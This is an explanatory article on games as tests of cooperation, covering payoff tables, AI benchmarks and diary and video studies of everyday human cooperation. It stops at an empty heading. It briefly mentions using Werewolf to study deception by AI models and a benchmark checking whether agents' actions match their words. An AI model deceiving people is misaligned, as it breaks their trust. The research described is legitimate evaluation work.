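# Games as tests of cooperation: what they miss about everyday cooperation, and the search for better test environments

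## What does it mean to test cooperation with a game, and why do researchers do it?

Cooperation is action by which two or more parties improve their joint welfare. Drivers cooperate when they let one another merge, as do colleagues who divide up a report and states that share data on a disease. Biologists, economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied how cooperation arises and why it fails. More recently, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made it a subject of its own, called Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme for it. The paper defines a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It adds that if no worse outcome was possible, there was nothing to cooperate about. The definition doesn't depend on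 the parties' motives or on how outsiders are affected. Two traders who care only for themselves cooperate when they strike a bargain that suits both, and firms cooperate when they fix prices at their customers' expense.

Researchers mostly observe cooperation in games. An experimenter sets the rules, has people or computer programs play for points or money, and counts how often they cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about the merging drivers from these counts, and their disagreement is hard to follow without separating two meanings of the word "game".

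### Two senses of "game"

In game theory, a strategic game is any situation described by its players, the actions open to them and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. It need not be playful or artificial. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers who must each choose to work on problem C or problem D. The first strictly prefers C and would like company, while the second is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher knows the first one's preference, both choose C. Otherwise, the second may choose D, which leaves both worse off. Almost any interaction between people can be described this way, so the fact that life is not a game in the ordinary sense is no objection to using game theory to describe it.

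The term "game environment" is narrower and means an artificial world with fixed rules and a score, in which researchers test or train agents. Chess is one, and so is a laboratory session in which students play for small sums. The designer of a game environment sets the payoffs, whereas anyone who wants to model the two researchers as a strategic game has to find out or guess theirs. Doubts about games as tests of cooperation concern game environments, because a world with payoffs set by a designer may leave out whatever makes cooperation hard or easy in situations where nobody sets them.

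### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known example of both senses is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, used what they call its traditional payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
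| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore gets more by defecting whatever Column does, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for Column. If both players follow their own interest, each gets 1, when each could have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

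Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If one player switches to cooperation while the other still defects, the switcher's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off, and moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would make both better off. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are Pareto-efficient, even though they are unfair, because any change would leave the defector worse off.

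The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of a wider class of social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal conditions for two players. The payoff for mutual cooperation must be higher than the payoff for mutual defection (here 3 against 1) and for cooperating alone (3 against 0). Twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must also exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs (6 against 5). If the exploiter's payoff were 7 instead of 5, players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5, which is more than they would get from steady cooperation. Finally, players must have a reason to defect, which may be greed, if exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, or fear, if cooperating alone yields less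 than mutual defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, contains only greed. In the Stag Hunt, where hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will go after hares.

Repeating the game can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium too. One way is for both players to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect in every round after that. The first player to defect gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so neither player benefits from defecting first. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, can also sustain cooperation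 if the players value the future enough. But perpetual defection remains an equilibrium, and theory alone does not determine which of the two a given pair will reach, so researchers need experiments to find out.

### Interests that agree, conflict, or do both

Interactions differ in how far the parties' interests agree. In situations of pure common interest, whatever is better for one party is better for all, as with a fleet of warehouse robots that share a single goal. In situations of pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive situations lie between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course, gives the example of two friends who want to meet in town but cannot reach each other. Their interests are almost the same, but each slightly prefers a different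 café. The unit describes virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those within a family or a sports team.

Players whose interests are completely opposed have no reason to cooperate. If their interests are identical, they can cooperate and have no temptation to cheat, but they may still have trouble understanding each other and coordinating. Trust and keeping promises become problems only when the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. A researcher's choice of game therefore determines which of these difficulties the players can face.

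### From payoff tables to written scenarios

The simplest environments are matrix games, which give each player a few actions and a payoff for every combination of actions. Experimenters in economics, psychology, biology and political science have used them for decades, and AI researchers adopted them. They are now also used to test language models, the AI systems that produce text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play two-player, two-action games against one another, against simple human-like strategies and against people. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), tests language models on four social dilemmas and compares mechanisms meant to make cooperation rational.

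Board and card games add memory, hidden information and long sequences of moves. In Hanabi, players work toward a common score, but each sees everyone's cards except their own and they can exchange only a few hints, so success depends on reasoning about what a partner knows. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game in which players make and break alliances on a map of Europe, but they ally in order to beat one another.

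Video games add movement and time pressure. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one soldier, and the squad fights computer-controlled opponents. In Overcooked, cooks work together in a kitchen. Both are games of common interest within the team.

Researchers have also built simulated worlds to study social dilemmas among several agents. In Clean-up, agents earn reward by picking apples in an orchard whose river keeps filling with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a threshold. Cleaning the river earns no direct reward, so each agent would rather leave it to the others, but if they all do, the apples stop growing. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins of two colours, one assigned to each agent. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour,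 the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, each earns nothing on average. Melting Pot includes more than 50 such worlds and tests agents in them with unfamiliar co-players.

To cooperate in these worlds, an agent has to learn a sequence of actions, such as walking to the river, cleaning for a while and coming back, rather than choose a single "cooperate" move. To check that such a world is a social dilemma, researchers fix some policies (rules for acting) that they regard as cooperative and others that they regard as defecting. They run each pairing many times and enter the average rewards in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the conditions that Du and colleagues list, the world counts as a sequential social dilemma. Researchers can thus summarize a much richer environment as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after deciding which policies count as cooperative.

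The last group, text scenarios in which agents talk or negotiate in ordinary language, became practical with language models. Some of these are matrix games presented as stories. For example, *The Multi-Agent Minefield* maps 2,009 written scenarios of high-stakes AI risk onto six two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Others are less closely tied to a payoff table. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), SOTOPIA-EVAL scores whether agents reach their goals and follow social rules, while M3-Bench measures, among other things, whether agents' actions match what they said. Another recent survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes collections that span several of these groups, such as TextArena, which has single- and multi-player games played in words, and OmniGameArena, which includes solo, competitive and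 cooperative video games.

### Why researchers use games

The most obvious reason to test cooperation with a game is that it is easy to score. When two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma both choose the first row or column of the payoff table, they have cooperated, and nobody needs to interpret their behavior. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists this ease of classification as a benefit of experiments with learning agents and language models. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) argues more broadly that games are attractive because programmers can easily encode precise rules and rewards, while the players still have to plan ahead and draw inferences about one another.

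Games are also easy to repeat, which matters because a single negotiation may end well by luck. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models play against each other, and promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Researchers observing an office can't watch the same two colleagues settle the same quarrel a hundred times, each time with no memory of the last.

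Because games can be repeated, researchers can control the conditions and find causes, which is probably the best reason to use them. Crandall and colleagues wanted to know whether their learning algorithm, S#, could cooperate with people as well as people do with each other. In their culminating study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games through an interface that hid whether the partner was a person or the program. Players could send each other messages before each round in some sessions but not in others. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program. The records of play also showed that pairs of programs did better than pairs of people because many people stopped cooperating after they had started, and a good number broke their word. Researchers could hardly have isolated either effect by studying real partnerships.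 The control also limited communication, since players could choose only from a fixed list of phrases rather than converse freely.

A shared environment also lets researchers compare algorithms. The same team ran 25 algorithms through a large set of two-player games, at three lengths, and evaluated them on six measures. Relatives of tit-for-tat, which do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, were not consistently effective across the full set, a weakness that no single game would have exposed. In practice, a common task is not enough to make results comparable. Du and colleagues report that published results vary substantially even for the same algorithm on the same task, and they relay calls for standard protocols.

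In a small game, researchers can compute the equilibria and the outcome with the highest joint payoff before anyone plays. This gives them right answers to compare play against, which few tests of social conduct have. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, for example, scores models by whether they reach those outcomes. Games also let researchers study bad behaviour safely. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, recommends the party game Werewolf, in which some players must deceive the rest, as a way to study deception by AI models without real stakes.

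One of Google's arguments for testing models with games applies poorly to cooperation. Google values games because they get harder as the opponent gets stronger, so they remain useful tests as models improve. This is true of chess, but in a joint task a more capable partner often makes the work easier. The work is hard when the partner is confused, suspicious or used to doing things another way.

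### The convenience of zero-sum games

The most celebrated results in game-playing AI, in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. Researchers had good mathematical reasons to choose these games. A player can look for the strategy whose worst result is as good as possible, and that strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. If the game is written out as a table, a computer can find this strategy efficiently by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The strategy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against anybody. If a game has several equilibria, each player can pick a strategy from a different one, and the two strategies will still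 form an equilibrium.

Zero-sum games are tractable largely because a player doesn't need to care who the opponent is, but players who have to cooperate do need to care about their partner. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but two drivers who choose different sides collide. The property that makes zero-sum games tractable therefore also removes the difficulty of cooperation.

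Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI research had focused too much on games of pure conflict. Part of their evidence is a count of the possible games between two players who each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 pairs. Relabelling the actions leaves a game unchanged, so 144 of these games are distinct. The two rankings are exactly opposed in only 6 of them. With a third player, some pair will usually have a reason to work together, if only against the third. Pure conflict is therefore a special case among possible games, but the count doesn't measure how often each game occurs in real life. They "believe" that pure conflict is relatively rare there too. That judgement is plausible, since even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the most destructive forms of fighting, but it doesn't follow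 from the count.

Their other evidence is an analysis of citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent topics into work on common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, and then looked at which of these papers different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the sorting a rough proxy, and the figures show only that machine learning and reinforcement learning cited work on conflict relatively more, not that they studied nothing else. The work on conflict was also useful for other problems, since counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, later improved algorithms for mixed-motive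 games.

In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and they called for more work on cooperative games and complex social spaces. New benchmarks of social dilemmas and negotiation have since provided part of that work, but competitive games remain in use. Game Arena opened in 2025 with chess and added two-player poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly explained that the games were added because real-world decisions rarely rest on the perfect information of a chessboard. The added games hide some information from players but are still competitive,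 although the villagers in Werewolf have to cooperate with one another.

### What a score would have to show

A game of the right kind may still be a poor test. Psychologists and other social scientists distinguish several ways a test can succeed or fail, and three matter here.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates because they misread the payoffs gets the same cooperation score as one who is disposed to cooperate.

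External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that cooperation in current experiments justifies confidence about real situations, because the environments tend to be too simple. This simplicity makes results easy to analyse but hard to generalise.

Predictive validity is how well test scores predict later behaviour in the setting of interest. To measure it, a researcher needs the scores and a record of how the same people or systems later behaved in that setting.

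A game can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose the effect of messages that Crandall and colleagues found also holds in workplaces, so that people there cooperate more when they can talk. The experiment would then have external validity for that effect, even if the volunteers who cooperated most in the laboratory were no more helpful at work than the rest.

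## How does everyday cooperation differ from the games used to study it?

Researchers have collected little data on everyday cooperation, so it is hard to judge how well games represent it. Balliet, Molho and colleagues note in *Prosocial and punishment behaviors in everyday life* that most tests of theories about prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others) have relied on experiments. Two projects provide some of the missing data. In one, people in the Netherlands reported on their dealings with others several times a day for a week. In the other, researchers filmed people at home and in their villages on five continents and counted how often they asked one another for help.

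### Five dimensions of a social situation

Comparing a laboratory game with an everyday situation, such as a shared deadline, requires terms that fit both. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, supplies some. They started from the two-by-two payoff table and split the variation in each person's outcomes into the parts due to that person's own action, the other person's action and the combination of the two. From these parts they derived four dimensions on which situations differ, and Kelley and other colleagues later added two more.

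In *How do people think about interdependence?*, Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) examined whether ordinary people see situations in these terms. They wrote 242 statements that might describe a situation, asked people how well each one applied, and found that the answers grouped into five of the six dimensions. To illustrate the five, suppose Ruth and Daniel work in the same office and owe a client a joint report by Friday.

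- Mutual dependence is how far each person's outcome depends on what both of them do. It is high for Ruth and Daniel if the client won't pay for half a report.
- Power is how far one person can settle the outcome for both while the other cannot. Daniel has more of it if he can send the report without asking Ruth.
- Conflict of interests is how far the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. Ruth and Daniel both want the report finished, but each would rather the other gave up Thursday evening.
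- Future interdependence is how far their behaviour now will affect their later dealings, such as whether Ruth agrees to work with Daniel again.
- Information certainty is how far each knows what the other wants and how their actions affect each other.

Coordination, or whether one person's action changes how the other's action affects them, was the dimension that dropped out. People may notice it but find it hard to put into words. The remaining five dimensions help predict cooperation, explaining 24% of the variation beyond what a rival way of describing situations could explain.

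A single payoff table can show mutual dependence, power and conflict of interests. It cannot show how present choices affect later interactions, or uncertainty about other people's payoffs. The simplest games therefore leave out two of the five differences that people perceive between situations. Game theorists can represent the first by repeating a game and the second by hiding some of its payoffs, but an experimenter has to choose to do so.

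### A week of reports from the Netherlands

Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, used experience sampling, a method in which researchers contact people at random moments and ask what they have just done. They followed 139 couples, who filed 6,766 reports on situations with their partner, and 284 other people, who filed 7,248 reports on situations with anyone. Participants received seven messages a day for seven days, between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Each time, they described the latest situation in a few sentences, rated it from 1 to 5 on the dimensions of interdependence, and rated how much each person's behaviour had benefited or harmed the other. The published analysis covers mutual dependence, power and conflict of interests, the dimensions that correspond to measurable features of a two-by-two table.

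Participants seldom reported conflict. They rated it above the midpoint of the scale in only 7.25% of situations with a romantic partner and 9.45% of situations in the wider sample. They rated power as exactly equal in 78.25% of situations with a partner and 69.4% in the wider sample. In both groups, they said their own behaviour left the other person worse off about 5% of the time. They said the other person's behaviour left them worse off in 5.07% of situations with a partner and 7.42% in the wider sample. The remaining reports do not all describe cooperation, because they include behaviour that made no difference to anybody. Participants also rated benefit to the other person rather than joint welfare, so a large sacrifice for a trivial favour would count as cooperative.

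Before their week of reports, the people in the wider sample played four games for money, once each, with an anonymous partner. They rated each game before learning its outcome, using the same scales they later used for daily life, so the two sets of ratings can be compared. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Maximizing Difference game. In the last of these, each player earns the most when both cooperate, so the only reason to defect is to finish ahead of the other player.

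| Game | Agreement of payoffs (−1 to +1) | Average rating of conflict (1 to 5) | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.80 | 3.23 | 56.1% |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 3.20 | 78.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.20 | 2.25 | 81.8% |
| Maximizing Difference | 0.80 | 2.12 | 89.3% |

The Prisoner's Dilemma had an average conflict rating above the midpoint of 3, while fewer than one in ten everyday situations exceeded 3. The most common everyday situation had medium to high mutual dependence, largely shared interests and equal power, and participants rated the Stag Hunt similarly. Conflict averaged 2.24 in situations with colleagues, almost the same as in the Stag Hunt. It averaged 2.41 with strangers, higher than with partners and friends but well below the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Lange and Columbus (2021) also describe encounters with strangers as fairly benign on average, and report that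 people rated power as equal in 56% of them.

The two players' payoffs agree to the same degree in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, yet players rated Chicken almost a full point higher for conflict. They apparently see much more conflict when a partner could exploit them than when a partner might only fail to cooperate out of fear.

If most of daily life does resemble the Stag Hunt, the usual obstacle to cooperation is not the one experimenters have studied most. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma need a reason to give up a private gain, whereas players in the Stag Hunt want the same outcome and need to be sure that the other player knows this and will cooperate. Columbus and colleagues suggest that in such situations, better common knowledge of everyone's intentions would help people more than appeals to their goodwill.

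The reports measure how people perceived their situations, which may differ from the payoffs they faced. A couple may face the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma over the washing-up but see little conflict because they care about each other, expect to share a kitchen for years, or trust each other to do their part. The game would then describe their payoffs correctly but leave out whatever leads them to cooperate anyway. Participants also rated the situations after they had ended, and a happy ending may make a conflict seem smaller in retrospect.

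There is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than private impressions, since partners who rated the same event agreed loosely. Both members of a couple reported on the same event in 1,781 situations. Their overall profiles of ratings agreed closely (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much of this agreement arises because most situations are alike. With that removed, the figure was 0.33, and for conflict alone the correlation between partners was 0.30. All the participants lived in the Netherlands, where courts, contracts and customs may already have removed many conflicts that people elsewhere have to settle for themselves. People also choose their company and tend to avoid those they clash with every time they meet.

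Rare situations can still matter a great deal, which is the usual reason for studying the Prisoner's Dilemma. Data from the Dutch couples partly support this argument. A partner's cooperative behaviour was associated with a larger rise in trust in high-conflict situations than in low-conflict ones (estimated effects of 0.11 and 0.04). People who reported more conflict over the week were also less committed to the relationship a week later. But when participants in a pilot study rated how important each situation was, their ratings rose with mutual dependence and were unrelated to conflict. Conflicts still seem worth studying for what they reveal about a person's concern for others.

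### A request every two minutes

We can learn little from ratings on a scale about what people do when they cooperate. For *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues searched video recordings of ordinary home and village life for moments when one person signalled a need for immediate help, with or without words, and noted how the other responded. A typical case is someone in a kitchen asking for a knife. The recordings covered 363 people in 112 interactions, lasting a little over 41 hours, in eight languages: Cha'palaa (Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (northern Australia), Polish, Russian and Siwu (Ghana).

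The researchers found 1,100 such events, or one every 2.3 minutes. The rate varied more with what people were doing than with their culture. Requests came every 1.7 minutes on average during cooking, housework and similar tasks, and every 7.7 minutes when people had sat down just to talk. In the 950 events with a clear outcome, people complied in 752 (79%), refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. Relatives were no more likely to comply than friends and neighbours.

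In most of the languages, people usually helped without a word. When they refused, they gave a reason in 67 of the 90 cases, and only 6 refusals were a bare "no". If someone in a kitchen asks for a knife, one person might answer "I'm busy, there's one in the drawer" and another might turn away in silence. A two-action game would count both as defecting, although the first answer helps the other person get a knife and leaves them with no grievance.

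Economic experiments have found that generosity differs considerably between societies. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. Researchers have run these games in many societies, often anonymously and for a day's wages or more. Rossi and colleagues, by contrast, found only modest differences in how people respond to small requests. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, and English and Italian speakers were more inclined to say something while helping. The two sets of results are compatible, since dividing a large sum with an anonymous person is more like sharing the catch after a successful whale hunt than like passing the salt.

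The films also cover only part of everyday cooperation. The researchers deliberately chose informal interactions among people who knew each other, and left out service encounters and work meetings. The help also took little effort, so a high rate of compliance with requests for knives is weak evidence about whether Ruth would give up her Thursday evening.

### The shared deadline as a payoff table

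An experimenter could easily turn Ruth and Daniel's week into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would choose to work hard or to coast, and coasting would count as defecting. The game would capture a real temptation, but it would also change the task in several ways.

Players in a laboratory game can read their payoffs from a table, but people cooperating in everyday life have to guess them. Someone working with a colleague may not know whether their manager will credit them both, or how much the colleague minds working late. The colleague may not know how much he minds until the day comes. Much of the work of cooperating consists of finding these things out, usually by asking, which players don't need to do when the game tells them the payoffs.

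The payoff table also limits them to two actions. In the office they could swap sections, drop the appendix, ask the client for an extension or borrow a colleague who is good with charts, and the best solution may be one that nobody thought of at first. Even a request to pass an object can get an unexpected response. Rossi and colleagues set aside 64 responses that fell outside their main categories. In some of these, the person asked handed the job to someone else or told the asker how to manage alone. Simulated worlds such as Clean-up, the orchard beside a polluted river, allow many more courses of action than a payoff table, but only those the programmer has provided for.

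Ruth and Daniel can change the rules as well. They might agree that each will work late only if the other does, and tell their manager so. To see how much difference this can make, take the Prisoner's Dilemma with its traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Now add a contract that binds anyone who signs it to cooperate if the other player signs too, and suppose that a signer whose partner has not signed defects. Ruth's payoffs become:

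| | Daniel signs | Daniel cooperates without signing | Daniel defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth signs** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Ruth cooperates without signing** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Ruth defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Signing is never worse for Ruth than defecting, and it is better if Daniel signs. It is always better than cooperating without a contract. Since Daniel's position is the same, two entirely selfish people can sign and collect 3 each. The contract removes the dilemma, and the useful skill is now proposing an agreement and making it binding. People can't always do this. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who is blocking the road while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let the cars behind pass, but one of them might take the space, and a stranger in another car has no way to promise not to.

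An experimenter usually decides who plays and when the session stops. Suppose instead that Daniel and Ruth are writing a report together at work. A third colleague may join on Wednesday, Ruth may move to another project, and whether they write another report together depends partly on how this one goes. Even strangers cooperate more when they expect to meet again, according to research that Gerpott and colleagues review. Repeated games include this prospect, but the experimenter generally chooses the number of rounds or the probability of another one. Daniel and Ruth help determine that probability themselves. Daniel has a reason to do his share even if Ruth would never retaliate, because she could find someone else to work with.

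Most matrix games treat the players as equals, which fits everyday life fairly well, since the Dutch participants usually reported equal power. The exception was work under a supervisor, where they rated their own power at 2.73 on average, where 3 means equal power. Power had no direct relation to cooperation in the diaries, but conflict reduced people's own cooperation more when they had more power. Combinations of dimensions, such as this one, explained only about 1% of additional variation, so an experimenter who leaves out unequal power loses little accuracy on average. The omission would matter more in a conflict where one person has more power, for example if Daniel were Ruth's boss and wanted his own Thursday evening free.

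Everyday cooperation also differs in its timing. Daniel can't write about Ruth's figures until she has produced them and, unlike a player in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, he can see on Tuesday whether she has started. Working in turns lets either of them stop before wasting a whole week on an idle partner. It also favors whoever goes last, because by Friday morning the other person's work is already done. Turns are much shorter in conversation, where people exchange moves about once every two seconds and can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

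Participants in laboratory games are usually strangers to each other, but in the Dutch reports strangers accounted for 10.2% of situations and colleagues for 14.6%, while partners, relatives and friends made up well over half. Ruth and Daniel share a language, office customs and a memory of the last report. If Daniel tends to go quiet when he is behind, Ruth knows what his silence means. Dafoe and colleagues observe that much real cooperation relies on vocabularies, norms and precedents that existed before the parties met. Their example of what can go wrong without these is self-driving cars, which as of 2020 coped well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who asserted themselves by inching forward at junctions.

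Finally, an experimenter tells the players that their choices affect each other. Daniel has to notice for himself that Ruth's drafts have stopped arriving, guess that she is stuck, and realise that he could help. A person might do very well in every game they are invited to play and still be a poor colleague because they don't notice when they could cooperate. Studies of daily life also miss help that nobody asked for or thought to give, because the Dutch participants could report only situations they had noticed and the films captured only needs that someone had signalled. Both methods therefore probably make everyday cooperation look smoother than it is.

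### When there is more than one way to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everybody can agree on what cooperation would be. Ruth and Daniel might both be determined to cooperate and still fail, because they have different arrangements in mind. Suppose that they can organise the report in two ways. Under plan A they build it around Ruth's analysis, and under plan B around Daniel's case studies. Either plan would satisfy the client, but each of them gets a little more out of their own. If they prepare for different plans, the halves won't fit and both get nothing. With Ruth's payoff first:

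| | Daniel prepares plan A | Daniel prepares plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth prepares plan A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth prepares plan B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and Pareto-efficient, so neither criterion favours one over the other. Any rule that treats Ruth and Daniel alike will also rank the two outcomes as equal, because they have the same total payoff (5), the same payoff for the worse-off person (2) and the same product of payoffs (6). In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random, preparing their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then match only 12 times in 25, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 either would get by giving in to the other. Taking turns would give each of them an average of 2.5, but only if they agree to take turns and on who goes first.

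Suppose that developers train two AI agents separately for this game. One learns Ruth's role with a training partner, and the pair settle on plan A. The other learns Daniel's role with a different partner, and that pair settle on plan B. Each pair earns the highest joint payoff available, 5, in every round. When the two agents meet, one prepares plan A and the other plan B, so they score zero even though neither has tried to exploit anyone.

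Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues called such situations mixed-motive coordination problems in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from 2021. These problems have several equilibria, each of them best by some reasonable standard of joint welfare, and the players lose out if they follow different standards. In the main example, the players can agree on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and they get nothing if their choices don't match. The first agreement has the higher total, 5 rather than 4, but the second is better for the worse-off player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they studied, mutual cooperation is best by all the standards they considered, so testing agents in that game would not reveal that the agents follow different standards.

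They then trained small learning agents to play the game repeatedly. The agents used a variant of tit-for-tat, which follows a cooperative policy until the partner departs from it and then switches to punishment. Some agents learned to maximise total payoff and others to avoid unequal payoffs. Averaged over 40 training runs, pairs of agents that had trained together earned 3.97 and 1.01 if they maximised the total, and 2.00 each if they avoided inequality. Pairs from separate training runs did almost as well if they shared a standard, but pairs with different standards earned 0.00 each. These agents cannot recognise a partner that is cooperating by a different standard, so they respond to it as they would to a cheat.

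Agents trained with a different method, in which each accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns, failed in the same way, but less severely. They averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their own training partners, and 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other runs.

These agents could not talk, but present-day language models and office workers can. Talking helps, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Stastny and colleagues sketch a simple procedure in which each agent announces the agreements it would accept, and the two then pick one at random from those on both lists. If Ruth says she would accept either plan, Daniel can name only plan B and be sure to get it. Her flexibility prevents a mismatch, but she gets the worse share. If Ruth reasons the same way and names only plan A, no plan is on both lists and they again get nothing. Two drivers deciding whether to keep left or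 right don't have this problem, because neither has any reason to insist on one side.

### What a model can afford to leave out

A defender of games can accept every difference described so far and still support using them, because models are meant to leave things out. An experiment that kept everything about Ruth and Daniel's office would be as hard to interpret as the office itself. Researchers find out which features matter by removing most of them and varying one at a time.

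The Dutch study supports this defence. In the diary reports on daily life, people cooperated less where they saw more conflict of interests. The same was true in four games between anonymous players who could not talk and had no shared past. Perceived conflict accounted for about 44% of the difference in cooperation between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. People had rated their everyday situations after the event, so their view of the conflict might have been influenced by how well people behaved. In the laboratory, players gave their ratings before they knew the outcome, and the relation still held.

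Rossi and colleagues, who use only observation, make a similar concession. They argue that games should respond to real scenarios and test them, not merely recreate them. For instance, someone watching a shared meal would see the same food change hands whether people shared because they expected something in return or because others demanded it, but an experimenter can vary these reasons.

A missing feature therefore harms the inference only when it changes which behaviour succeeds. The experimenter who turns the office into a payoff table can safely drop the client's name and the colour of the carpet, since neither affects how well any of Ruth's options would work. Leaving out binding agreements does matter, because a selfish player who would otherwise defect does at least as well by signing one. The top scorer on a test without contracts could thus do worse than a good negotiator once contracts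 were available. Similarly, in a game with only one cooperative outcome, an agent that insists on a single plan looks just as good as one that can adapt. The difference appears only when they meet a partner who favours a different plan.

Whether an omission does harm also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Abstract games are easier to defend for testing claims about causes than for ranking individuals. A researcher testing whether messages increase cooperation can ignore differences in power, unless messages work differently between a boss and a subordinate. Researchers can ignore much less when they want to know which of two AI agents will make the better colleague, because asking, proposing and noticing help in an office but don't affect the score in a bare Prisoner's Dilemma.

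The criterion is hard to apply because nobody can tell by inspecting a game which missing features would have changed the best course of action. Experimenters can add a feature and see whether the same players still do best. They can also follow people from the laboratory into settings where all the features are present, and check whether those who cooperated in the game are the ones who cooperate there.

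## Do people's choices in laboratory games predict how they cooperate elsewhere?

Since at least 2000, researchers have compared people's choices in the laboratory with their behavior elsewhere, mostly with four games that economists use to study generosity, trust and cooperation. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money with another. The Ultimatum Game is the same, except that the other player can reject the division. In the Trust Game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the Public Goods Game, several players decide how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them.

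The Public Goods Game is a social dilemma for several players. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) gave four players £10 each, doubled whatever they paid into a shared fund, and split it equally. Each pound paid in returned 50p to every player, so the person who paid it lost 50p while the group gained £1. If all four paid in everything, each left with £20, and if nobody paid, each kept £10. A player who paid nothing while the other three paid in everything left with £25. Giving in the Dictator Game moves money from one person to another without adding to the total, so it measures generosity rather than cooperation. Economists call all four games "social preference games" because they take the choices as evidence of how much people care about what others get.

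### Levitt and List's doubts, and Camerer's reply

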